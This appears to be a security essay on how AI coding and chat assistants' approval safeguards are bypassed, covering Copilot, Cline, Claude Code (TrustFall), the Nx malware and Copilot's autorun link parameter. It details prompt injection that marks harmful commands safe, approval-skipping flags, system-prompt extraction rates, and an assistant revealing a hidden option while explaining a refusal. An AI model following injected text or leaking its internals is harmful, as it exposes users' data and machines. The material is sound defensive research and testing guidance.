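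Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and fixed it in August as CVE-2025-53773. At least two other researchers had found it, which suggests that it wasn't hard to spot. Official records make the flaw harder to find, because GCVE's copy of the CVE record lists the affected software as versions of Visual Studio 2022 before 17.14.12, which is a different program from VS Code. The record also classifies the flaw as command injection, as Microsoft did with CoSnitch.

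Since Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), released in September, Copilot has also asked before editing certain sensitive files. By default, these include system folders, files outside the project and files whose names start with a dot. The developers had also noticed that people turned on the global approval setting without much thought, some because they wrongly believed another feature required it. They renamed the setting and deliberately didn't carry over old choices, so anyone who wanted it had to turn it on again. They also added a prominent warning on first use.

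A list of protected files can leave out files that an assistant could use to skip approval. Embrace The Red found that Copilot could also write to files that define automated tasks or MCP servers, either of which can lead to running code. Many developers use several assistants in one project folder, and one assistant may be able to change another's permissions if each vendor protects only its own settings file.

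VS Code has since made it easier to turn approval off. In February, GitHub (2026) added a chat command that switches global auto-approval on or off, and suggested using it with a sandbox, which limits what commands can reach. The releases of March and early April let users choose a permission level for each session (GitHub, 2026). At the highest level, called Autopilot, agents approve their own actions. GitHub documents these options, but an assessor still has to check that text from a link or a web page can't trigger the chat command.

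### Approval decided by the model

A list of safe commands is hard to write in advance because the same delete command can remove a temporary file or a year's work, depending on what follows it. Filters that inspect commands have also failed in open-source coding assistants, according to research cited in Utevsky's *TrustFall*, because the text they checked was not the text that the computer finally ran. A language model can consider the whole command and its purpose, so some developers let it decide when to involve the user.

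According to its documentation, Cline, a coding assistant with published source code, has the model mark whether each command requires approval, rather than using a fixed list of permitted commands. Cline's instructions to the model, as copied in Prompts Library's *Cline*, require it to set this flag to true or false whenever it requests a command. If the user has turned on automatic approval for safe commands, Cline runs those marked as not needing approval without asking her. A separate setting covers commands marked as needing approval.

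The model that sets the flag also reads web pages and files that may contain hostile instructions. Text that gets it to run a harmful command may also get it to mark that command as safe, which would skip the approval step. The flag can catch commands that the model identifies as risky during ordinary work, but it offers little protection against prompt injection.

Cline documents this behaviour and the user has to turn it on, so it is a design choice with a known weakness. A similar error in Strands Agents Tools, described earlier, caused a real bypass. In both products, a value that the model supplies affects whether the product asks the user for approval.

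The remedy is to stop letting the model that proposes an action decide whether it needs approval. Cline already supports this for developers who build their own programs with its components. In an example from Cline's documentation, the developer's program sets the approval rule for each tool and can call a function that asks a person for approval. VS Code checks terminal commands against rules that the user can edit and shows which rule allowed a command. It also warns the user when a command would download content from the internet, because such content often carries prompt injection.

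In Claude Code's auto mode, model-based classifiers take over the approvals, which Anthropic calls a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails. A separate check looks for prompt injection in web pages, files and command output before Claude reads them. The classifiers can still make mistakes, but an attacker has to get past these checks as well as Claude itself.

### Project files and unattended runs

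Software teams often store an assistant's configuration with the project, so that everyone who downloads it gets the same tools. They also run assistants on build servers, which test proposed changes automatically with nobody at the keyboard. Both practices save a lot of repeated work. The risk is that whoever wrote the project files can make decisions for the person or server that opens them.

Utevsky's TrustFall research, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026, covers four terminal assistants: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four ask whether the user trusts a project folder, with "yes" as the default answer. Once the user accepts, the assistant starts the MCP servers that the project defines. These servers are ordinary programs with all of the user's access, so a malicious project can take over a developer's machine after one press of Enter, before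 the model has done anything.

The assistants differ in how much they tell the user first. Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, Cursor CLI warns about them without listing them, and the other two only ask the user to trust the folder. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog also warned that the project could run code and offered to trust the folder with the servers turned off. Claude Code also has settings that approve a project's servers in advance, and the project itself can supply them.

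Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. In its view, a user who accepts the trust dialog consents to everything in the project's configuration, including whatever it runs afterwards. Utevsky doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to decide what counts as a vulnerability, but he argues that the dialog doesn't give users enough information to consent, because people take "trust this folder" to mean the code inside it and don't expect programs that can read the rest of the disk.

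He also points out that Claude Code's warnings are inconsistent. If a project tries to turn off approval for Claude's built-in tools, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with refusal as the default. It shows no such warning when a project starts its own programs, though those programs can do at least as much damage. Anthropic's answer is that the two settings concern different parts of the product, and that extra protection for one doesn't prove that the other lacks a boundary. That may be sound as a definition of a vulnerability, but a developer who pressed Enter without knowing that a program would start is still in a similar position to one who saw the misleading dialogs described earlier.

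The argument that the user consented is much weaker on a build server, because the trust dialog never appears. A stranger can propose a change to a public project, and if the server runs Claude Code on that change, the stranger's program starts with access to whatever passwords and keys the server holds. Adversa AI demonstrated this on its own test project.

TrustFall relied on documented settings, but Utevsky complains that developers rarely read the settings reference and that the settings have names that sound like ordinary features. Anthropic had already fixed three related flaws. One started a project's servers before the trust dialog appeared (CVE-2025-59536), one let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker (CVE-2026-21852), and one let a project skip the dialog altogether (CVE-2026-33068). Utevsky criticizes Anthropic for dealing with one setting at a time. He would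 have the assistant ignore every setting in a project file that widens the assistant's powers.

Since Anthropic declined the TrustFall report, customers have to protect themselves. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that an administrator can set a central policy that project files can't override. Adversa AI's chief technology officer told the same outlet that he rarely sees companies use it securely. For build servers, Adversa AI advises running Claude Code only on changes that someone has already reviewed, according to SecurityWeek.

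Unattended work is also why many coding assistants have a documented mode that approves everything. Cline's *YOLO mode* describes one that approves file changes, terminal commands and even the switch from planning to acting, and warns that it disables all safety checks. Another program on the user's computer may be able to turn such a mode on.

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. When a developer installed one, its code looked for AI coding assistants on the computer, started them with their documented flags for skipping approval, and prompted them to search the disk for secrets. The attackers' code already ran with the developer's access, so the flags gave it no new permissions, but they let it use the assistants as capable search tools without asking the developer for approval.

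The remedy was to remove the infected packages and replace any stolen passwords and keys. This left in place the flags that skip approval, which legitimate automation still needs. A vendor can at least let administrators disable the approval-skipping mode on machines where nobody needs it, and stop project files from turning it on.

### An inventory of routes

In several of these cases, the vendor had protected one route and left another open. OpenAI separated web pages from the user's memories, but a link went straight to the model that had access to those memories. VS Code required approval to run commands, but not to change the setting that controlled whether approval was required.

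GitHub's researcher found two more gaps of this kind in VS Code, both since fixed. Copilot's tool for fetching web pages required approval unless the site was on a trusted list. That list was meant for a different feature, and the check was so loose that an attacker's address could pass as a trusted one. A second tool, meant for previewing local websites, would open any outside site without approval. An attacker could use either tool to send out private data.

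A product owner can look for such gaps by listing every route through which a prompt or an action can start. For each route, the list should record who can supply the input, which testable piece of code checks for the user's decision, and who is responsible for keeping that check in place. If the only safeguard is an instruction telling the model to ask first, the entry for the check should read "none".

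The table below shows where approval belongs on each route. Product owners should add what their own product does and name a person in the last column. If no one is named, a redesign can remove a check and no one will be responsible for noticing.

| Route | Who can supply the input | Where approval belongs | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text typed or pasted into the chat box | The user, and the author of anything she pastes | The page or program, which waits for her to send it | Chat interface team |
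| Link to the assistant's web page (ChatGPT, Rovo) | Anyone who can get a link to the user | The page, which waits for the user whatever parameters the link contains | Web team |
| Link that opens an installed program (Claude Desktop) | Anyone who can get a link to the user | The program, before it sends a prompt or installs anything | Desktop and mobile teams |
| Search box or other field that feeds the model (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Anyone who can link to that page | The page, with limits on what the model can do during a search | Search team |
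| Web pages, emails and documents that the assistant reads | Anyone who can publish a page, send an email or edit a shared document | The software that runs the tools, before each sensitive action | Tool and connector teams |
| Saved memory | The user, and the author of any text the assistant has read | The memory feature, before it saves a note | Memory team |
| Internal interface or built-in extension (Comet) | The vendor's pages, and any code that gets into them | The interface itself, for every caller | Platform team |
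| Approval settings (VS Code) | The user, her administrator and any program that can write to the settings | A settings store that the assistant cannot change | Settings team |
| Tool values that affect consent (Cline, Strands Agents Tools) | The model, and so anyone whose text it has read | The software around the model, using rules that the model cannot change | Team that runs the tools |
| Project files (TrustFall) | Anyone who can change the project | A specific question for each program, which project files cannot answer | Coding assistant team |
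| Command-line flags (Nx) | Any program that runs under the user's account | A central policy that can disable the mode | Coding assistant and policy teams |
| Scheduled jobs and build servers | Anyone who can start the job or change what it reads | Before the job starts, through a review of its input and narrow permissions | Automation team |

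## Questioning an assistant about its own hidden options

A vendor can fill in the inventory above from its own code. An outside tester can't see that code, but one easy way for her to learn which options a product accepts is to ask the assistant. Self-disclosure means an assistant's statements about its own design, options or safeguards, whether true or invented. CoSnitch began with a self-disclosure that was partly true.

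Varonis calls its method "meta-hacking". Its researchers first asked Copilot how a prompt could run without user action. Copilot said this was impossible and gave technical reasons. The researchers asked ordinary-sounding follow-up questions about each reason in turn, and the answers became more specific about how Copilot's page handles links. During another refusal, Copilot named the autorun parameter, described how it had once behaved and listed the protections that supposedly stopped it. The researchers built a link from that description, and the prompt ran.

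Only people with permission to examine the product should question an assistant about its hidden options, such as the vendor's own staff, testers under contract or researchers who follow the rules of a bug bounty programme. The tester should use a separate account with no real mailbox connected, because an assistant may run a tool when someone asks about it. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots on public websites, avoided asking live chatbots about their tools for this reason. The tester should also save the whole conversation and record the date, whether web search was on, and every option the assistant named, including those that turn out not to exist. Each named option is a lead that needs a controlled test before the tester can call it a flaw.

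### Why a refusal with reasons discloses more

A tester might ask the invented bank assistant from earlier whether a link can send a question without the customer pressing a key. If the assistant only declines to discuss it, she learns very little, because it may have no information on the subject or a general rule may have blocked the question.

Suppose the assistant replies instead that this can't happen, because the page always waits for the customer unless the bank's training mode is on. She now has three claims to check: that a training mode exists, that it affects the approval step, and that the waiting happens on the page. When an assistant explains why something can't happen, it usually names a safeguard, and therefore what would have to fail for it to happen.

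An unexplained refusal can also reveal something. If the assistant answers questions about nine settings but declines to discuss a tenth, the tester will look at the tenth, though she still has to work out why the assistant declined.

Vendors have a good reason to let assistants explain refusals, because a user whose request fails wants to know whether to reword it, change a setting or give up. Withholding all reasons in order to hide a parameter makes the assistant worse for every user, which is hard to justify when the vendor could delete the parameter instead.

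The reasons may also be false. A language model can produce a plausible explanation even without information about the product, and it normally has no access to the scripts on the page or the settings on the server. Copilot gave the option's correct name but the wrong status, as the test showed. A tester who believed the whole answer would have stopped there and left a working flaw in place. In another case, a tester who trusted the name and skipped the test might report a flaw in a product that ignores the parameter.

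### Four possible sources of a true answer

Copilot could have taken the parameter's name from its hidden instructions, a retrieved document or its training data, or it could have guessed.

The hidden instructions consist of the vendor's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, and descriptions of the tools. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors and found that most of the text specified how the product operates, while much less covered values or refusals. A stray mention of a link parameter would fit among such operating details. Even an instruction not to discuss a disabled option would have given the assistant the option's name.

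Kaya and colleagues asked website chatbots for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. Many chatbots answered with a date unrelated to the model, taken from documents retrieved from the website or from the site owner's instructions.

Training data can be years out of date, so a model might describe an option that the vendor has since removed, or miss that the vendor has brought one back.

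A tester can separate some of these by changing the conditions and asking again.

| Source of the name | Search and file access switched off | Same model without the product's instructions | Models from other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions or tool descriptions | Name still appears | Name disappears | Name rarely appears |
| Retrieved document | Name disappears | Name disappears, unless this model can search too | Name appears only if they find the same document |
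| Training data | Name still appears | Name still appears | Name may appear if the text was public |
| Lucky guess | Name may appear | Name may appear | Name may appear |

These are tendencies, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Outsiders often can't remove the product's instructions, because doing so requires developer access to the model and knowing which model the product uses.

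It is hard to tell by questioning an assistant whether it learned an option's name from training data or guessed it. The best way to find out is to look for a dated text that contains the name and is older than the model. No such text has turned up for autorun. Outsiders can no longer repeat the experiment cleanly, because news reports have printed the parameter's name and a newer model may have learned it from them. Microsoft could still settle the question by searching the instructions and documents that Copilot had in late 2025.

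### How often assistants reveal their instructions

Researchers have measured how often an outsider can extract a system prompt. Their results range from 1% to 100%, largely because they had different kinds of access and defined success differently.

Kaya and colleagues tested the chatbots on 300 websites that used the same popular plugin. Simply asking for the system prompt worked on 1% of them. The plugin also had a flaw that let a visitor's browser send a forged conversation history, including messages that appeared to come from the website's owner. With forged messages, the researchers obtained what looked like a system prompt from most of the chatbots, for an overall success rate of 73%.

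They had no copies of the real prompts to check the replies against, so they counted a reply as a success if it contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. The 73% could therefore include some made-up prompts, but probably not many, because about three quarters of the extracted prompts were small variations on templates from the plugin or other known sources.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports success on all 41 models tested. An automated agent made up to 20 attempts per model, adjusting its approach based on the results. A single request was enough for 33 of the models.

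The researchers treated answers as genuine if repeated attempts and different approaches produced similar meanings. They acknowledge that this measures agreement, not accuracy, when the true prompt isn't public. Only one model, Grok, gave the actual text of its prompt. Another 29% of models gave detailed rules, and 68% gave little more than a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless.

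Those vague answers should count for little, because some of the 41 models may have had few hidden instructions to reveal. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and developers who use a model this way normally write the system prompt themselves. A model with no hidden instructions could still describe itself as helpful and honest every time.

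The results are more informative where the researchers had the real prompt. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, their extract scored 0.89 for Grok, whose maker had published its prompt. The extracts for Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, two coding assistants with public source code, scored 0.87 and 0.67. Extracts can therefore be substantially right, but the scale compares overall meaning, so an extract could score well while misspelling a parameter. Someone looking for an undocumented option needs the exact spelling, because a product will usually ignore a name that is one letter off.

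Zheng and colleagues also found that 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one in repeated attempts. A model's answers about its own origin can therefore be consistent and still be wrong.

The studies disagree about whether telling a model to keep its instructions secret helps. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found such instructions effective, although GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 were highly vulnerable to extraction in its tests. Zheng and colleagues found that a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average similarity only from 0.72 to 0.68, and the score rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer instruction that described known extraction techniques lowered the average to 0.59. The results may differ partly because Zheng's agent could switch to another approach when one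 failed. Real attackers can do the same, so a vendor shouldn't rely on the more favourable result.

Tool lists can leak in similar ways. *Beyond MCP* (McCauley, Kan and Bonner, 2025), a study by the security company HiddenLayer, found that tool parameters could lead models from several companies to reveal hidden instructions and tool definitions.

Investigators can sometimes identify an assistant's tools without questioning the model. The plugin that Kaya and colleagues studied listed each chatbot's active tools in the web page's code, where any visitor could read them. The researchers found 144 chatbots with active tools this way. A list that the software produces is better evidence than a model's description of its tools, and reading it doesn't risk triggering a tool.

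A tester can also look up leaked system prompts in public collections before questioning the assistant. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of such prompts, found that copies of the same product's prompt in different collections overlapped heavily, but it could not fully verify that they matched the versions in use. Overlap is weak evidence that the copies are accurate if one collection copied from another, or if several people extracted the same convincing paraphrase.

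### An assistant that refused 130 times

A test by the security company Quarkslab shows that a long run of refusals can be misleading. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes the team's simulated attack on a customer's support chatbot in a pre-production environment. To protect the customer, El Yadini demonstrates the weakness on a replica for an invented health insurer.

In the replica, a router passes requests to five agents, each handling a different job within the assistant. The assistant also has four tools, a small store of internal procedures, a safety classifier and a guardrail in the system prompt. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab didn't know which model the customer used. The replica shows how the leak works, but not how often it would succeed against the real product.

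The team's first 129 attempts on the customer's chatbot asked it, in various forms, to reveal something about itself, and all of them failed. The team then tried requests that dictated the format of the answer without asking for information about the assistant. The first of these also failed, but the next, attempt 131, produced the first leak.

The team then obtained the structure of the router and its agents, records of tool calls with the values passed to them, and the output of the safety classifier. It also obtained documents the assistant had retrieved, with their metadata. Some of these were procedures written for support staff. A small script then collected the knowledge base one subject at a time. More than 200 attempts to extract the system prompt failed.

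The support chatbot protected its system prompt, which is what people usually try to extract. A tester who stopped after 100 refusals would have reported that it kept its internals private, and would have been wrong about almost everything else. The chatbot gave away data while answering questions about other things, whereas Copilot gave away an option while explaining a refusal.

El Yadini argues that a guardrail in the system prompt checks the question, not the answer. A request for a particular format doesn't look like a request for secrets, so the model complied. In the replica, the server then passed the model's output to the user unchanged. He concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix, and he doesn't blame LangChain, the software framework behind the assistant.

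An output filter is code on the server that checks each reply before the user receives it. For a support chatbot, the filter can be strict, sending only the text meant for the customer and blocking any reply that contains tool records, internal identifiers or document metadata. The wording of the request then matters much less, because the filter checks only the reply.

However, a filter that searches for fixed patterns may miss the same information once the model has translated, encoded or paraphrased it. "The only fix" is also too strong, at least for the staff procedures. If customers should never see those procedures, the company can prevent the model from leaking them by keeping them out of the store that the customer chatbot searches.

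An output filter would not have been a good answer to CoSnitch either. Copilot disclosed the parameter in an ordinary explanation, which contained no internal records for a filter to recognise. To catch it, Microsoft would have had to give the filter a list of its undocumented options, and a company with such a list can remove the options instead. Filtering is useful for information that is confidential in itself, but it doesn't fix an approval step that anyone who learns the parameter can skip.

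### When the same name comes back

A tester who has obtained the name of an option will naturally ask again in a fresh session. How strongly a repeated name suggests that the option is real depends on how often real and invented names recur, even though the repetition feels like confirmation. The following numbers are made up to show the effect.

Suppose assistants have named 1,000 options in a series of tests, and 50 of them, or 5%, are real. A real option comes up again in a fresh session with probability 0.6, and an invented one with probability 0.1. Then 30 of the 50 real options recur, and so do 95 of the 950 invented ones. Of the 125 names that recur, 30 are real:

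P(real, given that it recurs) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.24

When a name recurs, the estimated probability that the option is real rises from 5% to 24%, so about three out of four recurring names are still invented.

If every fresh session were an independent trial with the same probabilities, a second recurrence would raise the estimate to about 65% and a third to about 92%, which is high enough that many people would be ready to write the report.

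The sessions aren't independent, though, because the same model answers in all of them. Suppose that one sixth of the inventions have such natural names that they recur with probability 0.6, like real options, and that the rest never recur. The average for inventions is still 0.1, so after the first recurrence 24% of the remaining options are again real. But the only inventions left are those that recur as often as real options. A second recurrence leaves 18 real options and 57 inventions, so the share of real options is still 24%, and further recurrences won't change it.

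There is good evidence from a neighbouring field, code generation, that models repeat the same inventions. Models writing code sometimes tell the user to install a software package that doesn't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five recent models and checked the package names against the live public registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, depending on the model. The five models, which came from four companies, all had 104 invented names in common.

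Some of these invented names probably come from other products. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 38.9% of the most frequently invented package names for the programming language Rust clearly matched names from other languages or platforms. An assistant could similarly claim to have a parameter that belongs to a different chat program. The name would then be real, and might be well documented, but it would do nothing in the product under test.

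If different companies' models give the same answer, that is therefore a reason to suspect a natural guess. An answer that only one model gives may also be invented. Churilov cites an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues in which 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model.

A tester who asks whether an assistant supports a particular parameter may be supplying the answer herself. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests that included things that don't exist. When the request involved a nonexistent package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, the models went along with it 94% of the time. The tester should let the assistant name the parameter, and record any name she mentioned first.

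Testers can also make the opposite mistake and discard a real name. In an earlier version of his study, Churilov counted 127 package names as invented by all five models, but twenty-six of them correctly referred to real packages whose names in code differ from their names in the registry. Similarly, a parameter that does nothing on an assistant's website may work in its desktop program, or only in combination with another parameter, so one failed link isn't enough to show that the name is invented.

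None of these studies measured how often assistants invent parameters for their own links, so the real figures could be higher or lower than 5%, 0.6 and 0.1. This uncertainty hardly affects the choice of what to try, because a harmless test on the tester's own account takes a few minutes and a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw is worth that. It matters a great deal when deciding what to report, because a vendor that receives a report for every recurring name may spend most of its time investigating options that don't exist.

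### Is the method new, and does it work elsewhere?

Varonis describes meta-hacking as novel and claims it applies to any "agentic platform" (one whose AI can act for its users) that takes requests in ordinary language. Its published evidence is one success with one product.

Researchers were asking assistants about their internals before CoSnitch. HiddenLayer published its work on tool parameters in May 2025, seven months before Varonis reported CoSnitch. Zheng and colleagues' agent most often simply asked the model to describe its own instructions. CoSnitch's target may be new. The earlier researchers mostly wanted the text of the system prompt, whereas Varonis used the reasons Copilot gave for its refusals to find a switch in the surrounding product, and then showed that the switch worked.

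Varonis's published account makes even this one success hard to assess. It says in one place that Copilot exposed the weakness "during normal use", and in another that its researchers deliberately kept pushing and manipulated the model into cooperating. A caption refers to the disabled "parameters", which may mean only q and autorun, or may include others that Copilot named but that did nothing. TechRadar suggests the technique may affect other AI models, but its article relies on Varonis's report and describes no further test.

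The refusals that Quarkslab and Kaya's team met are some evidence against the claim that the method works everywhere, but not a direct test of it, because neither team set out to question the assistant about its reasons for refusing. They do suggest that the method needs an assistant that gives reasons, since a tester can't follow up if the assistant only repeats that it can't help.

A vendor could measure the method's value better than any outsider, because it can list the options its product accepts. It could question its own assistant in many fresh sessions, then count how many of the options the assistant names exist and how many existing options it never names. A tester who relied on questions would miss those unnamed options. If several vendors published such counts, Varonis's claim could be properly tested.

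### Secrecy as a defence

Keeping internals secret does have some value. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system prompt can contain a model's rules for refusing requests and their exceptions, and that an attacker can plan around them. Secrecy also slows attackers down. Quarkslab's team needed 131 attempts to get anything, and that many strange questions from one account might attract attention if somebody is watching the logs.

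But the delay only helps until someone publishes the option's name, after which attackers no longer have to find it themselves. Secrecy also hides the option from well-meaning testers, who might have reported it sooner. Zheng and colleagues conclude that current technology can't keep system prompts secret. This goes beyond the evidence, since many of their extracts were vague and Quarkslab never obtained its customer's prompt. Still, a vendor can't know in advance that its own prompt will stay secret.

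Some information, such as passwords, access keys and customer records, has to stay secret because disclosing it is itself harmful. Vendors should keep it out of the model's input wherever the task allows, and filter the model's output where it doesn't.

The existence of a link parameter should not need to be secret. Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. An approval step should meet the same standard, so its designers should assume that an attacker has read the system prompt, the tool list and the name of every parameter. If Copilot's page had met that standard, Copilot could have named the autorun parameter to anyone who asked without putting users at risk.

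## Confirming a suspected option, searching by other means, and reporting it

To confirm a suspected parameter, a tester has to show that adding it changes what the product does and that nothing else explains the change. Suppose the fictional bank assistant has now named the parameter that turns on its training mode.

### Permission, accounts and a harmless prompt

A tester under contract needs a written scope that lists the products and accounts she may use, the dates, whether she may run automated tools, and whom to call if something goes wrong. An outside researcher relies on the vendor's published rules instead. In its rules of engagement for online services, Microsoft encourages researchers to create test accounts and to try to bypass restrictions in a system prompt. It forbids them to access other people's data, generate excessive traffic, or exploit a flaw beyond the initial proof.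 A researcher who reaches someone else's data by accident must stop, tell Microsoft, delete the data and acknowledge this in the report.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer assistant, also asks researchers to test with a personal account and, where possible, to include "MSOBB" in the account name to show that it is used for research.

The tester should create two accounts so she can check whether the link works for someone who didn't make it. Neither account should have any connectors until she has confirmed that the link submits the prompt automatically. She should then connect a mailbox or file store containing a few invented items to learn what a submitted prompt can access.

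Her test prompt should be harmless, and she should be able to see easily whether it ran. A request to add two numbers works well because the answer doesn't appear in the link. If the prompt asked the assistant to repeat a word, that word would also appear in a prefilled box, and she might mistake the prefilled text for an answer. If she uses different numbers each time, she can match each answer to one page load.

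Each time she loads the page, she records the time and time zone, the account, the browser version and any conversation identifier. Web assistants, unlike installed programs, often show no version number, so she should also save the page's script files, which identify the release better than a date does.

### Sixty page loads

The test uses four links. One carries the text alone, one the text plus the candidate option, one the option alone, and one the text plus a made-up option of similar length. The made-up option is a control, in case the product behaves differently whenever an address contains something unexpected.

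She opens each link in three browser states:

- the first account, in a browser profile that has visited the assistant before
- the first account, in a new profile with nothing stored
- the second account, in another new profile

The first two states differ only in what the browser has stored, and the last two only in the account. With five repeats of each combination, the test takes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 page loads. She should shuffle the order of the loads. If she ran one condition in the morning and another in the afternoon, a release at noon could look like an effect of the option.

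She should open each link by clicking it on a plain page hosted on another site, as a victim would. OpenAI's fix for ChatGPT depended on whether a request came from another site, so a link pasted into the address bar may behave differently from a clicked one.

She then leaves the keyboard and mouse alone for 30 seconds and notes whether the box is empty, filled or submitted. She also checks the account's conversation history from another browser, because a prompt can run on the server without its answer appearing on the page. At about a minute per load, the whole test takes an hour.

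| Text alone | Text + candidate | Candidate alone | Text + made-up option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Submits | Nothing | Waits | The candidate causes automatic submission |
| Submits | Submits | Nothing | Submits | The text parameter submits by itself, and the test cannot show what the candidate adds |
| Waits | Submits | Nothing | Submits | An extra parameter is enough, so the candidate's name may not matter |
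| Waits | Waits | Nothing | Waits | The candidate had no effect on these accounts at this time |
| Waits | Submits | Submits something | Waits | The candidate also acts without text from the link, perhaps on a saved draft |
| Empty box | Empty box | Nothing | Empty box | The text isn't arriving, so the test cannot show whether the candidate would submit it |

If the bank's page submits the question in all 15 loads with both the text and the candidate, and in none of the other 45, five repeats per state are plenty. In each browser state, five loads have the text alone and five have the text and the candidate. If the candidate did nothing and five of those ten loads had submitted the question for an unrelated reason, the chance that they would be exactly the five with the candidate is 1 in 252.

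Repeating a test helps much less when an option works only for some users. Companies often release a change to a small share of accounts first, and an account usually stays in the group it starts in. If one account in ten has the option, there is an 81% chance that neither of the two test accounts has it, and opening the link another hundred times won't change that. If the link does nothing, the tester should report that it had no effect on two accounts on a given date. She can't conclude that the option doesn't exist, but the vendor can check which accounts have it.

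Caching can cause the opposite error. A browser may keep an old copy of the page's scripts, so an option may still work in the used profile after the vendor has removed it. That would still matter to users, whose browsers may also keep old scripts.

Accounts can also differ in subscription, country, language or administrator policy. If the two accounts give different results, she should change one of these at a time rather than average the results, which would hide the difference.

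### Other ways to search

The controlled test needs a candidate option, which can come from the assistant or from other sources. Web testers have searched for unlisted parameters for years, and they have tools that automate much of the search.

PortSwigger's *Checking for hidden inputs with Burp Suite* explains how the tool Param Miner guesses the names of hidden inputs from a word list and from the target's own traffic. It sends a request with each guess and another without it. If the responses differ, the site probably supports that input. According to Kettle, who wrote the tool, it can test up to 65,536 names in one request. When a batch changes the response, a binary search finds the name responsible by repeatedly halving the batch, 16 times for a full one.

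Intigriti's *Discovering hidden parameters* lists two free alternatives, Arjun and x8. ZAP's *The Param Digger Add-on GSOC 2022* (2022) describes a similar add-on for ZAP, a web security scanner.

These tools suit ordinary websites better than assistants. They compare the server's responses, but a script in the browser may read the parameter only after the page has arrived. The server would then return the same page with or without the option, and the tool would miss it. An option like autorun also needs a second parameter, so guessing on a bare address would not find it. An assistant's responses often vary between requests, which can produce false hits.

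A tester could instead have an automated browser open the links and watch for a submitted prompt. At five seconds per load, trying 10,000 names one by one would take almost 14 hours. The test could also create thousands of conversations, so she needs explicit permission to run it.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the assistant | Names in its instructions, documents or training data, and lucky guesses | Options it has no information about | An account |
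| Reading client code | Parameters that the page or program handles itself | Server-only options, and code sent only to other accounts | A browser or a copy of the program |
| Reading configuration schemas | Settings that a product accepts, with their permitted values | Most link parameters, and settings left out of the schema | The installed program or its source code |
| Comparing releases | Options added, renamed or removed between two versions | Options present in both, and server changes | Copies of both versions |
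| Automated parameter discovery | Inputs that change the server's response | Effects that appear only in the browser, and unusual names | Permission to send many requests |
| Reviewing server routes | Addresses and inputs that the server accepts, including internal ones | Options that exist only in the page or program | The vendor's source code |

For a link that submits its own text, an outsider should usually start with the client code. The page has to read the address before it can fill the box, so she can search its scripts for the code that does this and see which other parameters it reads. Scripts on commercial sites are usually compressed, with shortened variable names, but parameter names generally survive because they have to match the address exactly. If Copilot's page handled autorun itself, an outsider could have found the option this way without asking Copilot anything. Varonis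 says its researchers didn't need to reverse-engineer anything, so its account doesn't show whether the page did handle it.

Comparing releases is most useful after a fix. If an update removed one parameter, a tester can check whether a neighbouring one still does the same job. Comparing releases also helps show when an option first appeared. Old installers are often easy to get, but old versions of a web page exist only if somebody saved them.

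Vendors have a better method than outsiders because their engineers can start from the function that sends a prompt to the model and list all the code that calls it. This finds options whatever their names are, as well as routes that don't involve a link. The engineers still need the controlled test, because reading code doesn't reliably show whether it runs.

Asking the assistant is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and may turn up a name that is in no word list. But the answers are the least reliable of the six, so she should check any names against the client code before spending an hour on page loads.

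### How severe is it?

Once the tester has confirmed an option, the vendor will want to know how much harm it can do. Most vendors use CVSS, a scoring formula that FIRST, an American non-profit, owns and maintains. The Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24301, scored 8.8. A CVSS score comes with a vector, a short string that records each judgement behind the number. The vector Microsoft published for this flaw has eleven entries after the version number. Each gives a metric's abbreviation and the initial of the chosen value, so "AV:N" means the attack vector is the network.

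The first eight entries produce the base score. Microsoft hasn't explained its choices, so the reasons below are inferences from Varonis's account.

| Metric | Value | Likely reason | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can send the link from anywhere | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
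| User interaction (UI) | Required | The victim has to click | 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged | Microsoft treated the harm as staying inside Copilot's security boundary | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | Copilot could send out private email | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | High | An attacker could alter Copilot's memory | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | High | Nothing in Varonis's account explains it | 0.56 |

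With the formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, anyone can check the result:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

Base score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8

The last three entries describe the situation at the time of publication: no proven exploit code (E:U), an official fix (RL:O) and a confirmed flaw (RC:C). They lower the score to 7.7. Varonis published a working demonstration the same day, which would justify changing the first entry to "proof of concept" and raising the score to 7.9.

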